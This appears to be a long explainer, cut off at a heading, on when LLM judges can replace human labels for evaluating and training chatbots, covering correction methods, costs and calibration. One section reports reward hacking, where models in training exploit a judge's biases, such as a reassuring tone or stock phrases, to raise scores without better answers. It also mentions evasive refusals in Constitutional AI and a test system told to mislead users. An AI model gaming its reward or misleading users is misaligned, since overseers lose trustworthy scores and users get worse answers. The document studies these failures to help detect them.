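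A team should report the corrected figure with an interval that reflects both the number of verdicts and the number of human labels, whichever correction it uses. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, intervals based on raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide. Intervals that wide can reveal a large difference between two models, but ranking close competitors requires many more labels.

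### How many outputs people should label

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such a study. The team first works out n*, the number of human labels it would need without a judge. If the judge scores all N outputs, the number of human labels becomes:

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.7 and a team would need 200 human reviews (n*) without a judge. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, the team needs 65 reviews, but if it scores 400, the team needs about 93. Each additional output saves less human work, because the number of reviews can never fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

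Kim's value of 0.7 is optimistic for a leading model, because ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 under the conditions of Dorner and colleagues' theorem. With ρ = 0.6 and 5,000 chatbot replies, a team would need about 690 human labels instead of 1,000.

The team also has to estimate ρ before it starts, usually from a pilot. With 50 pilot labels and a measured correlation of 0.6, the true value could plausibly be between 0.4 and 0.75, giving factors from 1.2 to 2.3. A team that plans with the measured value may end up with an interval that is too wide, so it makes sense to plan for a lower correlation and stop early if the judge turns out to be better.

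If the supply of outputs is unlimited, the best mixture also depends on prices. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the share of outputs that people should label. For a judge whose scores the team has already calibrated against human labels, their rule becomes:

share = √( (price of a verdict / price of a human label) × (1 − ρ²) / ρ² )

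At the earlier prices of 1.25 cents per verdict and $2 per crowd reference label, and with ρ at 0.6, people should label about one output in ten. To match 1,000 human labels, the team would collect about 6,430 verdicts and 680 human labels for $1,440, compared with $2,000 without the judge. The saving is 28%, less than the 36% that unlimited free verdicts would allow. Under the rule, people should label every output if the judge's errors are too large for its price.

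With very few human labels, even the best correction is unstable, because the team has to estimate the judge's reliability from those few examples. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range, also derived from the labelled examples. This can introduce a small bias but makes the estimate more stable. They report up to 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when they also group outputs by the judge's confidence. The largest gains came with the fewest labels.

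No method seems to be best in every case. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to combine model and expert labels, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Design-based supervised learning often removed more bias and used expert labels more efficiently, but its results varied more between datasets.

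### Which outputs people should label

A random sample puts as many labels on easy cases as on hard ones. If the judge is less reliable on some kinds of output, people should label more of those. Kim gives the example of 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 human reviews, the most efficient plan uses 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. A plan with 150 reviews in the first group and 45 in the second reaches the same precision but needs 195 reviews, more than twice as many.

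The advantage over reviewing both groups at the same rate is smaller. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. For most teams, finding a better judge will help more than refining the sample.

Angelopoulos and colleagues decide separately for each output whether to send it to the more expensive rater. The probability of sending it rises with the judge's expected error, and the most doubtful cases are always sent. The team then has to weight each correction by the inverse of that probability. If people label a tenth of the easy replies and half of the hard ones, a judge's error counts ten times on an easy reply and twice on a hard one. Without these weights, the hard cases would distort the average.

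On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the baseline budget. But the expensive rater in that test was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to imitate it. Imitating another model may be much easier than predicting human votes. In a test with human labels on whether a source supported an answer, the random and selective methods both still improved on the baseline. The selective method did little better than the random one because the cheap rater was not good enough at recognising its own mistakes.

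A team can also group outputs by the evaluated model's own confidence instead of using a judge. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models for a confidence score with each answer to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Many models were overconfident, but answers with higher confidence were still right more often. With 200 human labels spread over the confidence groups in proportion to their size, the typical error in the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.46 points, about what 250 labels drawn at random would give. Giving each group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups.

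### The break-even price of a human label

Verdicts cost money too, so a judge that saves a few human labels may not lower the bill. Choi and colleagues calculate the price above which human labels are expensive enough to justify a judge:

break-even price = c × D / (√(θ(1 − θ)) − √A)²

Here c is the price of a verdict and θ is the model's true accuracy. A measures the uncertainty from estimating the judge's error rates, and D measures the uncertainty from the limited number of verdicts. If A is at least θ(1 − θ), human labels alone are better, whatever the price of a verdict.

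Small differences in judge accuracy greatly change how expensive human labels must be before a judge saves money. Suppose the model being measured is right half the time and each judge verdict costs 1.25 cents. A judge that is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers saves money once a human label costs more than 31 cents. At 87% accuracy the break-even price is $2.75, and below 85.4% the judge doesn't save money at any label price.

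Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. On MMLU-Pro, only six pairs had a break-even price, at about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. The best case was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. If a crowd reference label cost $2, using the judge would save money for four of the six pairs. At about $39, the cost given earlier for having two or three doctors label a reply, it would save money for all six. On MMMU-Pro, which combines questions with images, no pair had a break-even price.

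When one label was much more common than the other, high accuracy was again a poor guide to whether a judge would save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly graded 84% of the answers from GPT-5.5, which was right most of the time, but a team using this judge would have needed four times as many human labels as a team without a judge.

The study understates the value of judges because it uses the error-rate formula. It also overstates their value in one respect, by assuming that the team can choose how many right and wrong answers people label, although nobody knows which answers are right until someone checks them. With the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, any judge whose scores correlate with human ones saves money once human labels cost more than a break-even price. At 1.25 cents per verdict, that price is about 11 cents per human label for a correlation of 0.6 and 53 cents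 for a correlation of 0.3.

A weak judge can be worth running when experts supply the labels. If a study needs 1,000 reference labels from doctors at $39 each, a judge with a correlation of 0.3 would save about $3,100, and one with a correlation of 0.6 would save about $13,000. These savings are net of the cost of the judge's verdicts, but not of the cost of developing the judge.

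## Do human labels or judge labels train a better model for the money?

On budgets of up to $1,000, judge labels train a better small chatbot than human labels do. With a much larger budget, human labels can do better on general helpfulness. Human labels seem to be most useful when a team saves them for the cases its judge gets wrong and for checking the trained chatbot.

### Constitutional AI and the first comparisons

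In 2022 Anthropic replaced its human labels for harmfulness with labels from a model, but kept human labels for helpfulness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a chatbot that would help even with harmful requests. They had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, then trained it on the rewritten versions. The chatbot then wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to one of 16 written principles. A reward model learned from 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and its scores guided the rest of the training.

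Crowd workers found the result less harmful than a chatbot trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison was uneven because the workers who supplied the human labels often rewarded evasive refusals, whereas Anthropic told the workers who compared the finished chatbots to prefer replies that explained their objections. Anthropic could have collected 182,831 new human labels under the new instructions for about $122,000, at the earlier crowd rate of 67 cents each. Rerunning a judge with reworded principles would cost about $2,300, at 1.25 cents per verdict.

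Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and judge labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took pairs of responses that people had already labelled and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label them again. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. People rated the trained models' responses. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out human preferences it predicted correctly.

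| Task | Measure | Human labels | Judge labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | Rated harmless | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Raters who compared the two trained models directly had no clear preference on summaries or helpful dialogue, so the judge's labels did as well as human ones despite producing less accurate reward models. Accuracy was also a poor guide to raters' preferences when the judge's prompt changed. A simpler prompt gave a more accurate reward model for summaries (77.9%), but raters preferred the resulting summaries only 41% of the time.

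Lee and colleagues estimated the price of a judge label at 6 cents, using GPT-4's rates at the time, and a human label at 67 cents, based on Google Cloud's annotation service. For the roughly 92,000 pairs of summaries, that comes to about $5,500 and $62,000. But both models learned from the same number of labels, so the experiment did not test the effect of the extra judge labels that the same money would buy. Pooling the two sets of labels did not help. On summaries, the combined model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

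### What a fixed budget buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference pairs on equal budgets. They trained three small open-weight models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. The human pairs came from existing datasets and cost an estimated $1.30 each. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations or posts and two responses to each, and a judge model, Qwen-3-32B, picked the better response. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries.

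| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $200 | 153 | 19,600 | 10,300 |
| $300 | 230 | 29,400 | 15,500 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers added the $13,000 tier because a few hundred human pairs are too few to train on meaningfully.

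Nearly all the synthetic money went on judging. The table gives the cost of the two full datasets.

| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompts and responses | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Total | $1,068.23 | $2,124.42 |
| Usable pairs | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per pair | 1.02 cents | 1.94 cents |

Judging cost so much because Qwen-3-32B voted 32 times on every pair. On helpfulness, 92% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority on average. A single vote would therefore usually have produced the same label, and would have cut the total from $1,068 to about $48. The labels would have been noisier, but a team with little money could start with one vote and pay for more only if the results were poor.

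Each model first learned to imitate the better response in every pair. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs without a separate reward model by minimising this loss:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)))

Δ = ln(π(better) / π₀(better)) − ln(π(worse) / π₀(worse))

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β limits how far the model can move from π₀. Training reduces the loss by making the response labeled better more likely relative to the other one, so a wrong label trains the model to favor the worse response.

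A second judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored the trained models on 2,048 test prompts. For each prompt, it compared the trained model's response with a reference response that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the trained model's.

### Early gains from judges, late gains from people

Synthetic data improved the models quickly and then stopped helping. Most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and the first $100 on summaries. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that more data from the same writer and judge added little new information. They suggest tracking the share of unfinished replies as a simple warning sign, though it changed very little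 in some cases.

Human data needed far more money than synthetic data. For helpfulness, the best human source was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' responses using explicit guidelines. Up to $1,000 of this data barely improved any of the models. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The researchers tested no helpfulness budget in between, so human data could have caught up anywhere in that range.

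On summaries, human data did not catch up with synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% at its best synthetic budget. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, possibly because so little data damaged its existing skill. Its win rate returned to 42% at 6,000 pairs ($7,800) and reached only 53% at 12,000 ($15,600).

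Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data usually worked less well than using the better source alone. The splits gave 95–99% of the money to human data, but human pairs cost so much more that the 95% split still contained nearly seven synthetic pairs for every human one. For Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below both human data alone and the best synthetic result.

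Human labels were not always good either. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset counts a Reddit comment as better if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. All three models scored lower on helpfulness after training on it than before. Reddit scores also reward humour and visibility, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's replies. The researchers restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs with a clear gap in scores and took one pair per post, but this did not fix the problem.

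### Limits of the comparison

A language model judged the results, and people checked very little of its work. Two of the paper's authors each labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80%. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60%. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show whether the judge favours models trained on another judge's labels.

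The judge's instructions may also have affected the results, because for summaries they put format and conciseness ahead of coverage and accuracy. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic ones, so the human data's poor results may be partly due to length.

The study's synthetic route supplied new prompts and responses as well as new labels, and the models learned to imitate the better responses before they learned from the preferences. The human summary dataset dates from 2020, when models wrote worse summaries, so the synthetic route may have won partly because its models had better examples to copy. The study did not test generating the same new responses for about $16 and paying people to choose between them. Lee and colleagues kept the responses the same and found that judge labels worked about as well as human labels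 in two of three tasks and better in the third. Their result supports using judge labels when money is short, but does not explain why synthetic data stopped helping so early.

The price used for human labels comes from an Anthropic project that cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples, in which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful replies. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and their conclusions held. At 67 cents per label, $1,000 would buy about 1,500 human pairs, but even after training on 3,000, Qwen's summaries were still worse than before training. Cheaper crowd labels would therefore narrow the gap but not close it, and expert labels would widen it.

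The budgets also leave out the cost of training, which rises with the number of pairs. The experiments used about 9,650 processor-hours in total, which would cost about $4,800 at an assumed 50 cents an hour. That is more than the cost of both synthetic datasets.

All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters in each. A stronger writer and judge might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, and a larger trained model might respond differently to the same human data. The results are most useful to a team that trains models of about this size, and of little use to a frontier laboratory making the same choice.

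### Saving human labels for hard cases

Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and judge labels without regard to which pairs needed a person. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to decide which pairs judges should label next, and to show the judges how. They worked in rounds:

1. People label a small set of pairs. They may use search engines, run code and consult other models, but they remain responsible for the verdict.
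2. The team trains a reward model on judge labels and tests it on the human ones to find its mistakes.
3. For each human-labelled pair, the team retrieves similar unlabelled pairs, taking more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. Several judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

If the reward model gives probability p to the response that people preferred, the number of pairs retrieved in step 3 is:

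k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A pair that the reward model gets wrong adds eight similar pairs, a pair at 60% adds four, and a pair at 90% adds one.

Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. Judges and reward models then filtered tens of millions more without further human work, leaving 26 million for training. The best standard model in the series, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

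Liu and colleagues also tested what people contributed in the first round. Filtering the new pairs with judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Giving the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

The value of the human labels depended heavily on how people made them:

| Human labelling method | Average score | Gain |
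|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus notes on the task and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Plus search engines, other models and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain may be chance, since the three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Ordinary crowd labels are most like the labels in that row, so a team that buys many quick labels may get little from them. The full protocol must take longer per label, and the experiment does not compare the extra gain with the extra cost. It also tested only reward models, whose scores Lee and colleagues found to be an imperfect guide to the chatbots they train.

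Another approach is to let a model label everything first and send people only the doubtful pairs. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model labels the whole dataset, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. When the reward model's scores conflict with a label, the label is probably wrong, so a person corrects it, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports quality comparable to full human annotation with less than half the human work.

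This kind of routing misses any mistake that the reward model has learned from the judge, such as a preference for flattering replies, so a team should also send people some randomly chosen pairs.

Judge models may be of little use at the start if their labels don't match the preferences a team wants to capture. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) had five models of up to 14 billion parameters label pairs from Anthropic's human preference data. None beat chance by more than about a percentage point. The largest model's labels matched 47% of the human labels, but 71% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by another model.

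They then trained a probe on a model's internal activations, using 500 human labels at $1.30 each, or $650 in total. The probe matched 57–62% of the labels in Anthropic's data, close to the 63% agreement between human annotators. It could then label 50,000 more pairs for training. Models trained on the probe's labels beat models trained directly on the 500 human labels, though a judge scored that comparison too. The judges' failure probably does not extend to much larger models. Lee and colleagues' reward model, trained on PaLM 2 L's labels, predicted 68% of preferences in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

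Developers can also train a judge without human labels. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues at Meta (2025) had a vision-language model generate good answers and deliberately flawed ones, then trained it to tell them apart. After four rounds, its accuracy rose from 38% to 54% on one test, but only from 32% to 33% on the safety questions in another. Putting a wrong number in a caption is easy, but creating realistic safety failures may be harder, and alignment researchers are likely to need human labels for those.

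### How training exploits a judge's errors

A judge that is accurate at the start of training can become a bad guide by the end, because the chatbot changes in response to its scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the scores mostly averages out over many replies, but a chatbot can raise its average score either by improving its replies or by writing the kind of reply that the scoring bias favors. Suppose a judge gives an extra point for a reassuring tone. A reassuring reply with a true quality of 6 then scores 7, the same as a plain reply with a true quality of 7. If reassurance is easier to learn than accuracy, the chatbot will become more reassuring, and its score will rise even if its answers do not improve.

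*Chasing the Tail* (2025) credits Gao and colleagues (2023) with highlighting this over-optimisation in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling, where a system generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues also saw it in Constitutional AI. With too much training, their chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Rewording the principles, using several of them, and giving the reward model less extreme labels all helped.

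Rubrics give the judge less freedom, but they do not remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubrics. The weak judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76–83% of criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

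At regular points in training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak judge was therefore false. HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The strong judge costs much more to run, but a team that trains for a long time with the weak judge may pay for hundreds of steps that make the model worse.

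A stronger judge cannot correct a rubric that leaves something out. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, frontier judges preferred the trained model's replies when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's when they judged the replies as a whole. Training had made the replies more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Models made both comparisons, so people would still need to judge whether the replies had become worse for the reader.

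### Checking with fresh human labels

To detect over-optimisation reliably, the team needs people to judge the chatbot's current replies, because human labels collected before training describe replies it no longer writes. The team can save a copy of the chatbot at several points in training, have each copy answer the same new prompts, and ask annotators to compare the answers with the starting model's, without telling them which model wrote which. If the judge's score keeps rising while people's preference for the trained model levels off or falls, the team should go back to an earlier copy.

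*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used a small check of this kind. Three people and four judge models separately compared 150 pairs of responses, one from before training and one from after, in random order and without knowing which was which. If three crowd labels cost $2 per pair, a check like this would cost about $300. With 150 comparisons the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the check would detect a large decline but could miss a small one. Five checks would cost $1,500, roughly as much as 1,150 human training pairs at Banerjee and colleagues' price.

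A cheaper signal can help a team decide when to pay for a check. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model in training write replies with the rubric provided, then measured how likely it would be to write the same replies without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's requirements. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The measure needs no other judge, but it cannot detect faults in the rubric.

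The human results can also guide the next round of training. *Chasing the Tail* argues that a reward model's accuracy matters most among the best responses, since training moves the chatbot towards them. So new labels are probably most useful on pairs of strong replies from the chatbot's latest version, where the judge's remaining errors do the most damage. These pairs are also the hardest for people to judge, so a few careful labels are likely a better check than many quick ones.

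## When does developing a judge pay for itself?

A judge pays for itself within a few projects if it replaces at least half of the crowd labels that each large project would need. If experts would have supplied the labels, it can pay for itself in the first project.

### The break-even point

Suppose each project needs n labels, and a human label costs c_h. Without a judge, the labels cost n × c_h. With one, the judge labels all n outputs at c_j each, and people still label v outputs to check or correct it. The saving per project is:

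saving = (n − v) × c_h − n × c_j

If the judge costs D to develop, the number of projects needed to recover that cost is:

break-even = D / ((n − v) × c_h − n × c_j)

In the formula, D covers only the costs that the judge adds. It leaves out guidelines, recruitment and pilot rounds because both routes need a human pipeline. The sycophancy judge priced earlier cost about $9,400 to develop, but $6,000 of that went to work a human project also needs, so D would be about $3,400.

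The next example uses illustrative figures: a more cautious D of $10,000 and 5,000 labels per project, at $1.30 per human label and 1 cent per judge label. The prices follow Banerjee and colleagues, whose $1.30 covers only annotators' pay.

| Projects completed | Human labels only | Judge plus 300 human labels per project | Judge plus 2,500 human labels per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,500 | $10,440 | $13,300 |
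| 2 | $13,000 | $10,880 | $16,600 |
| 3 | $19,500 | $11,320 | $19,900 |
| 4 | $26,000 | $11,760 | $23,200 |

With 300 human labels per project, the judge saves $6,060 per project and pays for itself in the second. With 2,500 labels, it saves $3,200 per project and pays for itself in the fourth.

A few hundred human labels may be enough when the judge's labels are for training and people only check them. Measurement usually needs more. When the model being measured is at least as good as the judge, the judge can save at most about half of the human labels, so 2,500 is close to the best case.

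Expert labels change the result, and the judge pays for itself in the first project. At $30 each, 5,000 expert labels cost $150,000, while developing the judge and still buying 2,500 expert labels costs $85,050.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the number of projects needed to break even.

| Change to the example | 300 human labels | 2,500 human labels |
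|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Judge labels cost 10 cents each | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| The team rechecks the judge for $900 before every project | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Human labels cost 67 cents each | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Development costs $3,400 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Development costs $27,000 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Projects are a tenth of the size, with a tenth of the human labels | 16.5 | 31.3 |

In this table, project size affects the break-even point most, while the price of a verdict hardly affects it, even when that price rises tenfold. Small projects may take even longer to break even than the table shows, because a smaller project doesn't necessarily need fewer human labels to check the judge. If a 500-label project still needed 300 human labels for the check, the team would break even only in its fortieth project.

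A judge can also require so many human labels that it saves nothing. Choi and colleagues found pairs of models for which correcting the judge took more human labels than measuring the model directly. In such cases v is larger than n, so every project loses money and reusing the judge can't recover its development cost.

Choi and colleagues left out development when they compared the cost of a single evaluation with and without a judge, so the desired precision cancelled out. Precision matters once the comparison includes the development cost, D. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many labels, so a team that needs intervals half as wide recovers D four times as fast, as long as the judge saves the same share of labels.

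The formula also assumes that judge labels and human labels are equally useful. If training on judge labels produces a worse chatbot, part of the saving comes from accepting lower quality.

### Calibrating once and testing each new model

A team can lower v by reusing human labels from one model when it measures the next. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a way to do this and to detect when it fails:

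1. The judge scores the outputs of every system in the comparison. The team buys reference labels for a sample of one system's outputs and fits a curve that converts a judge's score into the expected reference label.
2. For each new system, the team applies the curve to the judge's scores and averages the results.
3. The team buys 50–200 reference labels for each new system and subtracts the curve's prediction from each label. The differences are called residuals.
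4. If the average residual is close enough to zero to be due to chance, the team keeps the calibration. Otherwise it recalibrates on labels from that system, or withholds the system's absolute score.

The fitted curve never falls as the judge's score rises, and it preserves the average of the reference labels. It can also account for reply length, which corrects a judge that scores long replies too high.

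The test in step 3 measures the right thing, because the average residual is exactly the error in the system's estimated score:

true average − estimated average = average of (reference label − predicted label)

Suppose the labels run from 0 to 1 and the curve predicts an average of 0.72 for a new chatbot. The team labels 100 of its replies and finds an average residual of −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.02, so the residual is three standard errors below zero and the calibration fails. The chatbot's true average is probably closer to 0.66.

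A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. With the same standard deviation, a check with 50 labels would often miss an error smaller than 0.08, and a check with 200 would often miss one smaller than 0.04, although leading models can differ by less than that.

For the same reason, the method is still subject to the limit on how many labels a judge can save. It reuses labels by assuming that the judge's errors carry over from one system to the next, and a small test can rule out only large departures from that assumption. Under the conditions of that limit, ruling out small errors requires at least half as many new labels as measuring the new system directly.

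### A 14-fold saving, with GPT-5 as the reference

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, answered by five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a new system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version of the 70B model told to confuse and mislead the user. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano was the judge.

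The reference labels came from GPT-5, another OpenAI model, rather than people, and both models received the same scoring prompt. The experiment therefore shows how well a cheap model can stand in for a more expensive one from the same company. People's labels may be harder to predict, and the judge's errors may carry over less well.

The calibration passed the test for every system except the one told to mislead. That system's average residual was −0.31, meaning the calibrated judge had overrated it by 31 points out of 100. Its place in the ranking did not change, so Landesberg and Narayan would report its rank but not its score.

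GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much per label as the judge. The table gives the costs for 5,000 prompts and five systems, and adds the cost of testing the four new systems, which the original total leaves out.

| Method | Reference labels | Cost of reference labels | Cost of judge scores | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 labels everything | 25,000 | $55.00 | None | $55.00 | |
| Calibrated judge, no tests | 250 | $0.55 | $3.50 | $4.05 | 14-fold |
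| With 50 test labels per new system | 450 | $0.99 | $3.50 | $4.49 | 12-fold |
| With 200 test labels per new system | 1,050 | $2.31 | $3.50 | $5.81 | 9-fold |

Sharing the calibration accounts for part of the saving. For a single system, the method costs $1.25 instead of $11.00, a saving of 8.8-fold.

For the $4.05, the calibrated judge ranked 99% of system pairs correctly. It averaged 94% across all the sample sizes and labelling rates tested. Raw judge scores, which need no reference labels, averaged 91%. Some of these comparisons were easy, since four of the ten pairs included the system told to mislead. Calibration improved the absolute scores much more, reducing their typical error by about 70%.

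The 14-fold figure is relative to labelling every output, which few teams would do. For the same $4.05, a team could buy about 1,840 GPT-5 labels, or 368 per system, and skip the judge. Whether the judge beats that option depends on how closely its scores follow the reference labels and how well the calibration carries over.

### A test with objectively correct answers

A second experiment used programming problems, where software tests supplied the reference labels. The judge was GPT-4o mini, calibrated on programs written by GPT-4o. The calibration passed for two versions of GPT-4o with different prompts. It failed for a version told to write faulty code and for GPT-4o mini itself, whose programs the calibrated judge overrated by 6.5 percentage points.

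Landesberg and Narayan attribute the second failure to the judge assessing its own work, but a weak judge would explain it equally well. GPT-4o's programs passed the tests 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini's 80.9%, a difference of exactly 6.5 points. The calibrated judge had in effect given both models the same score, as it would if it could barely tell working code from faulty code.

More generally, a calibration learned on a good system pulls the estimate for a worse one up towards the good system's average, and the pull is stronger when the judge is weaker. In another of their experiments, they calibrated a judge on chatbot comparisons in which the first answer won 30% or 70% of the time, then applied the calibrated judge to a set in which the first answer won about 51% of the time. The estimates were off by about 14 points. The error-rate formula described earlier stayed within 1 point,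 although it was less precise when the two sets matched.

A calibration is therefore safest for comparing systems of similar quality, such as several versions of one chatbot. It is most likely to fail when comparing an old model with a much better one, which is a common reason to run an evaluation.

### The square-root rule

A team that calibrates once has to divide its budget between judging more prompts and buying more reference labels. Suppose it compares P systems on the same N prompts and buys m reference labels. The error in each system's score has two sources:

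variance = E / N + K / m

E measures how much scores vary between prompts, and K measures the uncertainty in the calibration. The cost is:

cost = P × N × c_j + m × c_h

An extra prompt costs P × c_j, because the judge has to score every system's answer. One more dollar spent on prompts therefore lowers the variance by E / (N² × P × c_j), and one more dollar spent on reference labels lowers it by K / (m² × c_h). The budget is best divided when these two are equal, which gives:

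m / N = √( P × (c_j / c_h) × (K / E) )

Reference labels become more worthwhile as the number of systems rises, because every system benefits from the same calibration and each prompt costs more to judge. With four times as many systems, it is worth collecting twice as many reference labels per prompt.

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the judge cost 6.4% as much as GPT-5, and K / E was about 0.45. The table applies the rule to those figures, then to human labels at $1.30 each and judge verdicts at 1 cent each. The second calculation assumes the same K / E, which would probably be higher with human labelers.

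| Systems compared | Reference labels per 100 prompts, GPT-5 | Reference labels per 100 prompts, people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 38 | 13 |
| 20 | 76 | 26 |

The number of labels per system still falls as a team evaluates more systems. On 1,000 prompts, a team using GPT-5 would buy 170 reference labels for one system and about 380 for five, or about 76 per system.

To keep costs down, Landesberg and Narayan bought fewer reference labels than their own rule recommends, using 5 per 100 prompts in their cheapest setting. At that rate, with 1,000 prompts, uncertainty in the calibration made up about 90% of the variance. A team should buy more labels if the calibration's share of the variance is larger than the labels' share of spending.

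The rule covers the calibration labels but not the tests. Each new system needs its own test, so if the team calibrates on m labels and tests each system on a further t, the human labels per system come to about:

v = m / P + t

With 250 calibration labels shared across all systems and 100 test labels for each system, v is 150 for five systems and about 113 for twenty. Adding more systems never brings v below 100, because each system needs its own test labels.

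### What limits reuse

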